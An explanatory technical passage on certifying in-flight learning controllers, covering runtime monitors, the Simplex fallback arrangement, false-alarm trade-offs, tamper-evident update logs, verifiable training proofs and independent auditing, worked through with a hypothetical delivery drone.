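The detector encloses the normal examples $x_i$ in the smallest possible sphere. The sphere's centre is a weighted average of the examples, $c = \sum_i w_i x_i$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Most of the weights are zero. The examples with positive weights lie on the sphere's surface and are enough to define it.

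Real flight data rarely fill a sphere neatly, so Liu and colleagues measure similarity with $K(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/s^2}$. This is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for very different ones, and $s$ sets how quickly it falls. A new data point $z$ counts as normal if

$$1 - 2\sum_i w_i K(z,x_i) + \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j K(x_i,x_j) \le R^2$$

where $R$ is the sphere's radius. The last sum is a constant that engineers can calculate beforehand. In flight, the computer only has to compare $z$ with the examples on the boundary.

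Liu and colleagues fitted the boundary to 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal flight in an F-15 simulator. They then simulated two ten-second flights, each with a failure halfway through. In one, the left stabilator jammed at 3 degrees, and in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty score rose after both failures, but more after the aileron failure.

The second monitor calculates four measures of how far the network's internal map is from the data it is learning. Liu and colleagues call them Lyapunov-like because they should fall towards zero as the learning settles, much like $V$ in a stability proof. The measures had no large spikes before the stabilator failure, and they spiked when each failure occurred. They were close to zero again within about 50 data points, or 2.5 seconds, after the stabilator jammed, but took longer after the aileron was damaged.

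Both monitors caught both failures, but this is little evidence that they are reliable. The tests covered one simulator and one of the network's five subnetworks, and Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate. The detector's inputs include speed and altitude, and 40 seconds of flight can cover only a small part of the speeds and altitudes an F-15 can reach. A harmless climb might therefore look as novel as a jammed tail. A looser boundary would avoid some false alarms but miss more faults, and Liu and colleagues say engineers need to test the threshold separately for each kind of data.

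They also propose using the detector to filter out abnormal data before it reaches the network. This would be risky after damage, when the data are abnormal because the aircraft has changed and the network needs them to adapt. A broken sensor also produces abnormal data, which the network should not learn from, and the novelty score alone can't distinguish damage from a sensor fault. The stability monitor can't either, because its measures fall to zero whenever the network fits its data, even if the data come from a loose accelerometer.

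Another option is to measure the aircraft's stability directly. Jacklin describes a method that NASA developed for the X-38, a crew return vehicle. The method added small elevator and rudder movements at chosen frequencies and calculated the stability margins in flight from the vehicle's response. The results agreed well with a simulation. Jacklin suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers, but this would be harder because the controller could change before the measurement was complete.

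### The Simplex arrangement

None of these tools shows whether the fallback controller could still save the aircraft if it took over now. The computer scientist Lui Sha designed the Simplex architecture around that condition. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby describes the architecture as an untrusted controller flying inside a protective envelope provided by a certified controller. When the aircraft reaches the edge of the envelope, the certified controller takes over.

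On the drone, the learning controller is the untrusted one and the fallback is the certified one. Suppose that the drone has a mass of 1.5 kilograms and is drifting away from its route at $v$ = 0.8 metres per second in still air. The fallback can slow it at $a$ = 2 metres per second squared. Switching takes two control cycles, so $\tau$ = 0.04 seconds, and during that time the learned part may push the drone outwards with its full authority of 3 newtons, an acceleration of $b$ = 2. If the drone is $x$ metres off its route when the alarm goes off, it stays within its half-metre limit as long as

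$$x + v\tau + \tfrac12 b\tau^2 + \frac{(v+b\tau)^2}{2a} \le 0.5$$

The second and third terms are the distance the drone covers before the fallback takes over, and the last is the braking distance. Together these distances come to 0.23 metres, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback before the drone is 0.27 metres off its route. A monitor that switched only at half a metre would be too late, as the F-15's first safeguard was.

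The drone's recoverable states are the combinations of position and speed from which the fallback can keep it within its limit. For more complicated motion, Rushby suggests monitoring a Lyapunov function. An engineer finds a function $V$ that never increases under the fallback controller, and a value $c$ such that every state with $V$ below $c$ is within the aircraft's limits. The aircraft stays within those limits if the switch to the fallback happens before $V$ reaches $c$, with some allowance for the delay. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) proposes combining statistical monitors with reachability monitors, which calculate the states a system could get into from its present one.

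The inequality does not include any of the drone's 24 learned coefficients. Whatever values the update rule gives them, the drone will keep to its limit if the fallback brakes as hard as assumed, the learned part can't exceed 3 newtons, the switch acts in time, and the sensors report the right position and speed. An inspector can examine these conditions before approval because learning does not change them. The developer therefore has to prove less about the learning but more about the monitor and the fallback, and the proof has to cover every wind condition and payload the approval allows. The proof does not cover how well the drone flies inside the envelope, so a drone that learns badly could still trigger the fallback on every flight.

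Rushby proposes certifying adaptive controllers for healthy aircraft on this basis, and says engineers "(sort of)" know how to certify and analyse such systems. A conventional aircraft often needs as many as 30 sets of gains, all of which must be certified. If the conventional controllers only had to be safe, and the adaptive controller provided the good handling, a manufacturer could certify fewer and cruder conventional controllers. The learning would then save money and improve the aircraft's trim, a much more modest purpose than rescuing a damaged aircraft.

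Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, also argues that monitors should check the assumptions behind a safety argument. He considers software requirements poor targets for monitoring because they are so local that software can satisfy them while the whole system is in a bad state. His example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Its two fuel computers compared their health so that the healthier one could send commands to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the comparison selected the one that couldn't send anything. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. The crew found some tanks critically low on fuel and landed at Amsterdam.

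The assumption that the fallback can slow the drone at 2 metres per second squared is one worth monitoring. The monitor could compare commanded and measured accelerations throughout the flight and trigger a landing if the motors became too weak. Rushby warns that some assumptions are hard to sense, including those about which faults can occur.

### Running old and new versions side by side

If the operator updates the coefficients between flights, the drone can carry both the old and new versions. In shadow running, both receive the same sensor data, but only the old version controls the drone. A supervisor compares their outputs and switches control to the new version once there is enough evidence. NASA's disconnected F-15 network ran similarly, although engineers on the ground judged its output.

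Disagreement between the versions doesn't show which one is right, and a new version that always agreed with the old one would be pointless. For the drone's wind model, the supervisor can settle many disagreements by comparing both predicted forces with the force inferred from subsequent sensor readings. It can't determine where the drone would have flown under the new version, because the old version was flying it. Another difficulty, which Jacklin identifies, is that two different adaptive systems running in parallel might reach the same end state by different paths, so their commands would not be comparable along the way.

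Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, use a related arrangement in a framework they designed at a US Navy aircraft centre for software that tracks ships' decks from camera images. Each image classifier has a reserve set of weights and an active set that keeps learning. The active set replaces the reserve set if only the active set meets the performance standards. One setting also allows replacement when the active set is merely better, and another determines whether a person has to approve.

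Nobody labels the live images, so the system can't measure its own accuracy in service. It relies on substitutes, such as how well an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce familiar images) reproduces each new image.

Goodman and colleagues tested the framework on images of rotated digits rather than ship decks. A classifier trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees identified every digit turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those turned by 90 to 120 degrees. The autoencoder's errors generally grew as the images moved further outside its training range, which supports using those errors as a warning.

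When the digits turned by 10 degrees at each step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, which Goodman and colleagues describe as having slower change, retraining kept accuracy higher well outside the original range. The monitor also raised alarms for the versions that adapted slowly or not at all. However, the steps in the second set ranged from 5 to 20 degrees, so the speed of change may not fully explain why the results differed. Each result is an average of three runs.

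The framework's reserve weights would make a poor permanent fallback. Once the active weights replace them, the reserve also holds weights learned in service, so tests of the original reserve no longer apply. A drone could avoid this by keeping the approved coefficients in memory that updates cannot overwrite.

### When the learner and the monitor fail together

Suppose the drone's learned part fails on one flight in 10,000 and its monitor fails on one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 10 million. If a tenth of the learned part's failures come from a bad sensor that also misleads the monitor, both fail on about one flight in 100,000, a hundred times as often.

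Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a similar assumption about software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter picks the majority answer, in the hope that the programs will not fail together. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version through a million tests. Each version was extremely reliable, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence for this problem at the 99% confidence level. The software writer Jack Ganssle quotes their conclusion but notes its many caveats. Some proponents of N-version programming objected that better development practices could keep the errors independent.

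The experiment doesn't give a failure rate for a learner and its monitor, because the two usually do different jobs. A Simplex monitor that checks position and speed doesn't need to estimate the wind, so it is less likely to repeat an error in the wind model. But the experiment does show that using separate programmers doesn't guarantee separate errors. If the drone's manufacturer gives an outside company a specification with the wrong braking figure, the company may build that error into the monitor.

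A more obvious problem is that the monitors and the learner share sensors. The Confidence Tool uses the network's weights and training data, and the novelty detector uses its inputs and outputs. These are sensible choices for measuring the state of the learning, but a sensor fault can cause errors in the monitor and the learner together. With a loose accelerometer, the band could stay narrow and the learning could look settled. A monitor that used satellite navigation to track the drone's position could detect the drone leaving its route.

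### The price of a false alarm

The drone's monitor makes 60,000 checks in a 20-minute flight. Suppose each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent. About 6% of flights would then have a false alarm, so a fleet making 3,000 flights a day would have about 175 of them a day. If a real failure occurs on one flight in 10,000, the fleet would have one roughly every three days. Only about one alarm in 600 would be genuine, and the operator's staff would have good reason to start ignoring the alarms.

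A 95% band is especially unsuitable for triggering an alarm each time the measured force falls outside it. Even if the band is perfectly accurate, that should happen on 5% of checks, or 3,000 times per flight. Engineers could instead trigger the alarm when the band gets too wide, or when the force stays outside it for several cycles.

Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but uses time that the fallback may need. If the drone's monitor waits another tenth of a second, $\tau$ in the Simplex inequality rises from 0.04 to 0.14 seconds. If the drone is drifting at 0.8 metres per second, the monitor then has to trigger the alarm when the drone is only 0.08 metres off its route, instead of 0.27. A small gust could push it that far, so the longer wait might cause more false alarms than it prevents.

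### Reverting after damage

An unnecessary switch to the fallback may only delay a parcel if the drone is healthy, but it can cause a crash if the drone is damaged. Suppose a broken rotor pushes the drone sideways with 2.5 newtons, and the learned controller has adapted to cancel the push. The fallback, which has not adapted to the damage, can produce at most 3 newtons. If it takes over, it needs 2.5 newtons to counter the push, which leaves 0.5 newtons for braking. A drone drifting at 0.8 metres per second would then travel almost a metre before stopping. The Simplex proof assumes much stronger braking, so it no longer applies.

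The gradual handover that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would make the switch less abrupt but would not give the fallback more force. It might be safer to stop learning but keep using the current coefficients. This would keep the correction for the broken rotor, unless the alarm went off because the coefficients were already wrong. The Confidence Tool's signal to stop and restart learning could be used this way.

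In the simulations by Gupta and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, the monitors gave their worst readings soon after a failure, while the network was still adapting. Disconnecting the network at that point would remove it just before it became useful. In Liu and colleagues' milder case, waiting to see whether the learning settled would have taken about 2.5 seconds, which may be too long for a badly damaged aircraft.

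Switching learning back on is also complicated. Jacklin and colleagues expect that adaptive controllers will sometimes have to restart in flight, for example after a computer reboots. What a controller learns can depend on its starting values, so the restarted controller may not return to the solution that was keeping the aircraft in the air.

Rushby considers removing the Simplex envelope when an aircraft is damaged, so that the adaptive controller can do whatever is needed. That requires a way to decide when the damage is bad enough. He thinks an automatic switch would be "impossible to certify" and that pilots would never use a manual one. He also doesn't expect engineers to be able to state useful assumptions about damage in advance.

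He therefore concludes that, for damaged aircraft, engineers seem to need to verify the adaptive controller itself. One approach he suggests is to prove two statements that support each other: if the adaptation stays small, the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable, and if the conventional part behaves well, the adaptation stays small. A monitor could enforce this limit on the adaptation in normal flight, but someone would still have to decide when to lift it in an emergency.

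Rushby also doubts that rescuing damaged aircraft is a good reason to use adaptive control. Its proponents often cite the DC-10 at Sioux City, which lost its hydraulics, and the 737 near Pittsburgh, whose rudder swung hard over. In both cases he would prefer a better aeroplane to adaptive control. A delivery drone, unlike an airliner, can usually land within a minute or two. Its developer could have the monitor freeze the coefficients and command a landing, and the fallback would take over only if the drone kept drifting.

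## Update logs that the developer cannot rewrite

When the hypothetical delivery drone lands after an alarm, its coefficients show only the final result of its learning. To find out how they reached those values, an inspector has to replay the updates from an update log, which records each update and the data and settings that produced it. If the manufacturer builds the recorder and keeps the files, the inspector also needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed the log since the flight.

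### What a replay needs

Everything that affected an update has to be in the log, or the replay will not reproduce it.

| Entry in the log | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Starting coefficients | Every update builds on the values before it |
| Version of the program and its configuration files | On NASA's F-15, engineers could change the learning rates without changing the program |
| Sensor inputs, exactly as the update rule received them | A rounded or filtered copy produces slightly different updates |
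| Time of each update | A late or skipped control cycle can change the size of the correction |
| Random seeds | A rule that picks past data at random has to pick the same data again |
| Optimiser state | Some rules keep running averages of past gradients, which affect the next update |

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The drone's simple gradient rule uses no random numbers or running averages, so the last two entries in its log can be empty.

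Each of the 24 coefficients takes up 4 bytes, so saving them all after every update takes 96 bytes, or 5.76 MB for the 60,000 updates in a 20-minute flight. If the rule also reads 40 sensor values of the same size for each update, saving those adds 9.6 MB. A fleet that makes 3,000 flights a day would produce about 46 GB daily, which is cheap to store.

A network with 10 million weights would need 40 MB of storage per update, or 2.4 TB per flight. The manufacturer could save the weights less often, because an inspector with the sensor data can recompute the values in between. Saving them once every 1,000 updates, or every 20 seconds, would reduce the total to 2.4 GB per flight.

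Another way to save space is to keep only a hash of each update. A hash is a short number that a fixed algorithm computes from data of any length. With a sound algorithm such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so storing one per update takes 1.92 MB per flight, whether the system has 24 parameters or 10 million. For the drone, that is a third of the space the coefficients need, so the manufacturer might as well store both.

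An inspector who has only the hashes can use them to check files supplied later. If the manufacturer hands over the coefficients from update 31,407, the inspector can hash them and see whether the result matches the logged hash. With the starting coefficients and the sensor data, the inspector can replay the whole flight and compare hashes after every update. But nobody can work backwards from a hash to the coefficients, so an inspector can't use the hashes alone to test how the drone behaves or check whether a coefficient left its permitted range. The hashes also don't show how large a mismatch is, because changing the last digit of one coefficient produces a completely different hash.

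*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a hash can serve as a commitment. Someone who has given out a file's hash can't later substitute a different file without being caught. This only helps if the inspector receives the hash before the manufacturer has a reason to change the data. Otherwise, the manufacturer can edit a coefficient and compute a new hash in a fraction of a second.

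### From a hash chain to outside witnesses

The first protection is to link the hashes in a chain:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the record of update $t$, $H$ is the hash algorithm and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. If someone alters, removes or reorders records in the middle of the flight, the final hash changes, and an inspector who already has the original final hash will notice. If nobody outside the company has that hash, the manufacturer can change record 500, recompute the rest of the chain and present the result as the original.

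Digital signatures make it harder to rewrite a hash chain undetected. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a piece of data, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose a sealed hardware module on the drone signs the latest hash every second and never releases its key. The manufacturer can still recompute the chain but can't sign the new version, so anyone who checks the signatures can detect the change. They can also detect a log copied from another drone, because each module has its own key. If the module numbers its signatures and never resets the count, cutting off the end of one flight's log leaves a gap in the numbers before the next flight's log.

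*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a related protection for a machine that an attacker might later capture. The machine uses a secret key to authenticate each record as it writes it, then computes the next key with a function that nobody can reverse. An attacker who takes over the machine therefore can't change earlier records without detection. *Interesting bit of a quote*, by Travis H. (2006), reproduces Kelsey's caveat that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. The method is therefore much less useful against a manufacturer that controlled the recorder from the start than against an attacker who breaks in mid-flight.

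Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the start. They prefer to make the keeper prove its good behaviour to auditors rather than rely on tamper-resistant hardware, which must withstand an attacker with complete physical access. A drone manufacturer has that access whenever one of its drones comes in for repair.

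Their proofs use a Merkle tree, which lets an inspector check one record without going through the rest. Suppose the log has four records. The recorder hashes each one, combines the first two hashes into a new hash, does the same with the last two, and combines the two results into a single hash called the root. To show that record 3 is in the log, the manufacturer supplies record 3, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The inspector recomputes the root from these and compares it with the signed root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A record among 60,000 needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, and one among the fleet's 180 million daily updates needs 28.

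Crosby and Wallach report that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event is present in a log of 80 million events, while their prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. The fleet averages about 2,100 updates a second, so even that 2009 prototype could have handled the average load with a separate signing machine.

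A similar short proof shows that today's log begins with an unchanged copy of yesterday's, which exposes any old entry edited or removed between inspections. A hash chain can show this too, but only if the inspector processes every record added since the last visit. The difference in work matters because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, tampering goes undetected unless someone examines the log.

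The manufacturer could still keep two trees, one for the regulator and one for its insurer, each with valid proofs. Outside witnesses can expose this. A witness keeps a copy of the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old one. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but several are needed for confidence that everyone sees the same log. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* adds that once a log server has shown a reader a false version, it must keep showing that reader the false version forever, which makes eventual discovery more likely.

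#### The model already in use on the web

Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, so a certificate issued to the wrong party can help an impostor. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which anyone can look for such certificates. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes version 2.0, in which a log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts and browsers can refuse certificates that lack one. Website owners can monitor the logs for certificates they didn't request. Let's Encrypt, a certificate issuer, submits every certificate it issues and runs its own logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, updated in September 2026.

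Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data. A drone fleet could copy the browsers' rule by refusing take-off until an outside log had accepted the root from the previous flight. The logs would probably have fewer readers, though. Website owners can easily recognise a false certificate for their own site, but few people outside the manufacturer could interpret 24 wind coefficients, even if the manufacturer published them.

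Certificate Transparency also depends on some trust. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can show different versions to different readers, and they leave the remedy outside their specification. Witness networks are meant to provide it. transparency.dev reports that 15 custodians hold witness devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but that a single team, TrustFabric, is behind the network. Spreading the devices across different countries protects well against one dishonest custodian, but less well against a mistake in their shared design. transparency.dev calls for more independent organisations to run witnesses, and some already do. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes several that the network operator offers as a courtesy.

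### What these protections cannot expose

If the drone's accelerometer is loose, its false readings still go into the log. The module signs them, the tree includes them and the witnesses sign the root. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge the same limit in their system, where a malicious participant can insert garbage. An inspector can detect some false readings by comparing them with a separate source, such as a radar track of the same flight. Moving the signing into the sensor would stop anyone from altering the data on its way to the recorder, but a loose sensor would still sign bad readings.

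If the recorder drops a record before hashing it, the hash chain shows no gap. Replay may still expose the omission, because if the missing update changed the coefficients, the next one will start from unexpected values. A missing flight leaves the same clue if the drone carries its learning forward, but if every flight starts from the approved coefficients, the next log looks complete. Resetting the coefficients has statistical advantages, but because it can hide a missing flight, the sealed module should also count take-offs, and the inspector should compare the count with the operator's delivery records.

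The log can also be complete and accurate while the learning does harm, for example when the drone adapts to the eddies behind a tower block. The witnesses would not flag this, because they don't examine the log's contents. An engineer who reads the log may spot the problem, but the drone may have made several more flights by then.

### Replaying a sample of the updates

An inspector may not have time to replay every flight of a large network. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, propose a way to check only part of a training run. They designed it to let a company prove that it had trained a model itself, for instance in a dispute over a stolen copy, but the log they describe is close to what a learning system needs. The trainer saves the parameters every $k$ steps and records which data each step used, a hash of that data, and the settings. The trainer then encrypts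 this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

The verifier picks some of the saved copies of the weights, recomputes the next $k$ steps (one segment) from each, and checks that the result is within a set tolerance of the next saved copy. If a drone saves its weights every 1,000 updates and a flight has 60 segments, replaying six of them takes a tenth of the work of replaying the whole flight. Six segments chosen at random have a 10% chance of including the one that contains a false update, so a single false update will probably go unnoticed. A fault that recurs on every flight has about a 90% chance of being caught within 22 flights.

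Jia and colleagues have the verifier replay the segments with the largest changes, because valid updates tend to be small and a forger's errors should be easier to detect in large ones. This method suits the drone less well, because its coefficients might drift through thousands of tiny updates. An inspector could replay the segments with the largest changes and a few others chosen at random.

The manufacturer must commit to the log before it learns which segments the inspector will check. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, puts all the saved copies from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) under a single Merkle root. The scientist then keeps only the segments that the verifier later draws. A drone could similarly hold 2.4 GB of log data until it landed, send the root, and then delete everything the inspector had not requested. This saves storage,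 but if the drone crashes a week later, an investigator may need one of the deleted segments.

If the starting parameters come from earlier training, Jia and colleagues also require a proof for that training, and so on back to the beginning. If a drone that makes about 2,190 flights a year carries its learning from each flight to the next, the whole year forms one chain of proofs. If an honest log had a 99.9% chance of passing the check for each flight, the whole year would have only about an 11% chance of passing. Resetting the coefficients before each take-off limits each chain to one flight.

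Researchers have since forged some proofs of this kind (*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, 2022). A successful check of a sample is still useful evidence about an update log, but it can't replace control over who writes and keeps the log.

### Why a correct replay may not match

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If the computer starts with the last two, it gets −65,503, which it rounds to −65,504 because the format can't represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

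Processors of different designs add numbers in different orders, so they can get different results from the same calculation. Badash and colleagues ran the same short multiplication on two Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most large networks run on. The exact answer was 0.002. An A100 gave 0.0020 and an L40S gave 0, although neither was faulty. Such differences can grow over a whole training run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that models trained on different types of GPU can be about equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions. Software settings can make one type of GPU repeat its own results, but they cannot make it match another type.

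Badash and colleagues fed GPUs specially chosen numbers and inferred from the results how the chips group and round their sums. GPUs of the A100's generation add the first eight products, then the next eight, while the next generation adds all 16 at once. The team then wrote a simulator that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor, and it matched the GPUs exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The simulator is slow, but an auditor needs to run each computation only once.

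That makes exact replay possible for one operation on certain Nvidia chips, if the auditor knows which chip ran it. Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model, and other common operations need more reverse engineering. For a drone with 24 coefficients, the inspector can more easily replay the log on the same model of computer, with the order of additions fixed in the program.

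The alternative is to accept small differences. A four-byte number close to 1 has a rounding error of up to about 0.00000006, so if 60,000 such errors all went in the same direction, they would add up to just under 0.004. The gradient rule corrects some of these errors, because the same sensor data pull both calculations towards the same answer. The data don't correct errors in combinations of coefficients that the flight didn't test. To apply a tolerance, the inspector also needs the coefficients themselves, because comparing hashes shows only whether two sets of coefficients are identical.

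*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different sets of parameters may be close enough to the replayed result to pass. If the inspector accepts differences of up to 0.004, an unexplained change of that size would pass on every flight. Over 180 flights, about a month for one drone, these changes could add up to 0.72. To catch this, the inspector can start each replay from the result of the previous replay instead of the values in the log. Rounding errors in random directions mostly cancel out, so a steadily growing gap between the replayed and logged values would suggest another cause.

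### Proofs for an inspector who may not see the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing some of the numbers involved. For a learning system, the company could commit cryptographically to its sensor data and coefficients, then prove that the approved rule turns one set of coefficients into the next. The inspector can check the proof without seeing the data or the coefficients.

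Producing such proofs takes far longer than doing the calculation, and the time varies greatly between systems. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per training step for the Kaizen system. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives timings for a method that adjusts only a small part of a language model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports the speed of zkDL, which runs on a GPU.

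| System | What one proof covers | Time to produce it | Time for 60,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kaizen | A training step for VGG-11, an image network | about 15 minutes | 625 days |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A step that adjusts part of a language model | 17 or 31 seconds, depending on the setting | 12 or 22 days |
| zkDL | An update to a 10-million-parameter network | under 1 second | under 17 hours |

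These systems prove different calculations, so the figures in the table are not directly comparable. The drone's 24-coefficient rule should take much less computation to prove than any of them. Checking a proof can be very fast. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checked one step in 7.6 milliseconds and a combined proof of 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. But producing the proofs took 24 to 38 GB of memory, so a drone company would produce them on the ground.

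Checking a zero-knowledge proof may save an inspector little time compared with repeating the calculation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* gives an example from an older system, VeriML, in which checking the proof took 1.231 seconds and the original calculation took 1.523 seconds. For a small learning system that an inspector can replay in six and a half minutes, the main reason to use such a proof would be secrecy.

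To avoid the work of proving every update, Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove the finished model's score on a test. The trainer first commits to the parameters, and only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. Proving the score took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations.

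The same order of events would work for the drone. After landing, the manufacturer would commit to the new coefficients, and the inspector would then choose the wind conditions for a test. A proof could show how well the coefficients predict the forces in those conditions. This limited check of behaviour would not show which rule produced the coefficients, or whether the drone would hold its route once its own movements affected the learning.

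Hardware attestation is a less demanding way to check which program ran. When the drone starts up, a protected chip hashes the program before running it and signs the hash, and the inspector compares this with the hash of the approved version. The chip does this only at startup, so it takes no time from the control cycle. The hash must also cover the configuration files, because a change to the step size would otherwise go unnoticed. transparency.dev describes the ArmoredWitness, a device that verifies every stage from the chip's permanent memory to the running software. Its design is public, and outsiders can rebuild the same program from the source code. Attestation still relies on the chip to keep its key secret and report the right program, and it doesn't show whether the sensor data were true.

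### Who holds the keys and the copies

The sealed module should generate its signing key internally and never release it. If the manufacturer loads the key at the factory, it could keep a copy and sign a false log later, so an outside organisation should set up the module and register its public key. The log also needs at least one copy outside the company. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying records it holds. A witness's copy of the root can show that a missing log once existed, and a legal duty to keep the log would make someone answerable for its loss, but neither can restore it.

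The timing of the copies also matters, because the manufacturer could rewrite anything that has not yet left its control. Sending a 32-byte root and a 64-byte signature to the witnesses every second would total 115 KB per flight and leave at most 50 updates uncommitted. If the drone sent the root only after landing, all 60,000 updates would be uncommitted during the flight, and a drone that crashed would never send it.

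Airliners carry flight data recorders, which store measurements such as speed, height and control positions in cases built to survive impact and fire. A recorder for a learning system would also have to store the learned coefficients, which come to 4.8 KB a second for the drone. After an accident, government investigators take charge of the recorder, so the manufacturer doesn't decide who can read it, although its engineers may help to interpret the data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) draws on this tradition, including Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which covers accident investigation. A small drone may not be able to carry a heavy protective case, which is another reason to send data out during the flight.

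Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed a similar recorder for robots, called the ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that would record all relevant data, including the internal state of the robot's ethical decision-making component. An investigator could then see how the robot reached a wrong decision, which might not be clear from its movements. A recording of the drone's coefficients would serve the same purpose.

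*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard. The standard covers sensor data, the robot's movements and its control decisions, and lets the recorder be a separate device or a software module. This choice matters for independent verification because a software module on the manufacturer's computer is easy to install but leaves the record under the manufacturer's control unless something else protects it.

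In a later exercise, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident in which one volunteer wore an exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators, interviewed the people involved and compared their accounts with the recorded data. Testimony can fill gaps that logs cannot, as when a bystander to a drone crash saw the parcel slip. The exercise tested how people investigate such accidents, but it did not include a manufacturer trying to alter the record.

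### Replay without giving away trade secrets

A log complete enough for replay contains much of what a competitor would want to know, including the update rule, its settings and the data the drone learned from. It may also reveal where customers live. A manufacturer therefore has an understandable reason to withhold the log, even if it has no safety problems to hide.

Under an escrow arrangement, an outside organisation keeps an encrypted copy of the log and the program, and releases the key to investigators only in agreed circumstances, such as a crash. Nobody might notice a missing configuration file until an investigator tries to use the copy years later. The escrow holder could reduce this risk by having an inspector replay one flight from each new deposit.

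The inspector could instead replay the log on the manufacturer's premises, bringing the roots that witnesses had signed, checking the log against them, running the replay and leaving with only the result. The inspector should write a separate version of the update rule to avoid repeating a bug in the manufacturer's program. This takes little work if the rule is only a few lines long, but the two versions may round differently, so the inspector and manufacturer should agree on a tolerance beforehand.

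The manufacturer also doesn't have to reveal the whole log for each check. Jia and colleagues describe lazy verification, in which the trainer publishes hashes of its data and shows the verifier only the data needed to check the chosen segments. An inspector who replayed six of the drone's 60 segments would see a tenth of the flight's sensor data and could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered that data.

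Zero-knowledge proofs can hide all the data and coefficients, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that they don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too. This would matter little if the verifier is a regulator that has already seen the update rule to approve it. But a private auditor who also works for the manufacturer's competitors would learn the rule from the proof, so the manufacturer might prefer a replay on its own premises under a confidentiality agreement.

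## Who does the checking, and how independent they are

Even if the developer can't rewrite a log, someone still has to read it and report honestly on it. The best evidence on whether checkers do this comes from an experiment with factory auditors in India. Inquiries into the certification of an airliner and into a robotaxi crash describe two failures in detail. None of these cases involved a machine that learned in service, so they are evidence about people and contracts, and applying them to learning systems requires further argument.

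### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses a private auditor, pays the fee and receives the report, and a copy goes to the state's pollution regulator. The High Court of Gujarat set up this system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Under its safeguards, audit teams need specified qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certificates.

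*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably already skipping some of the readings.

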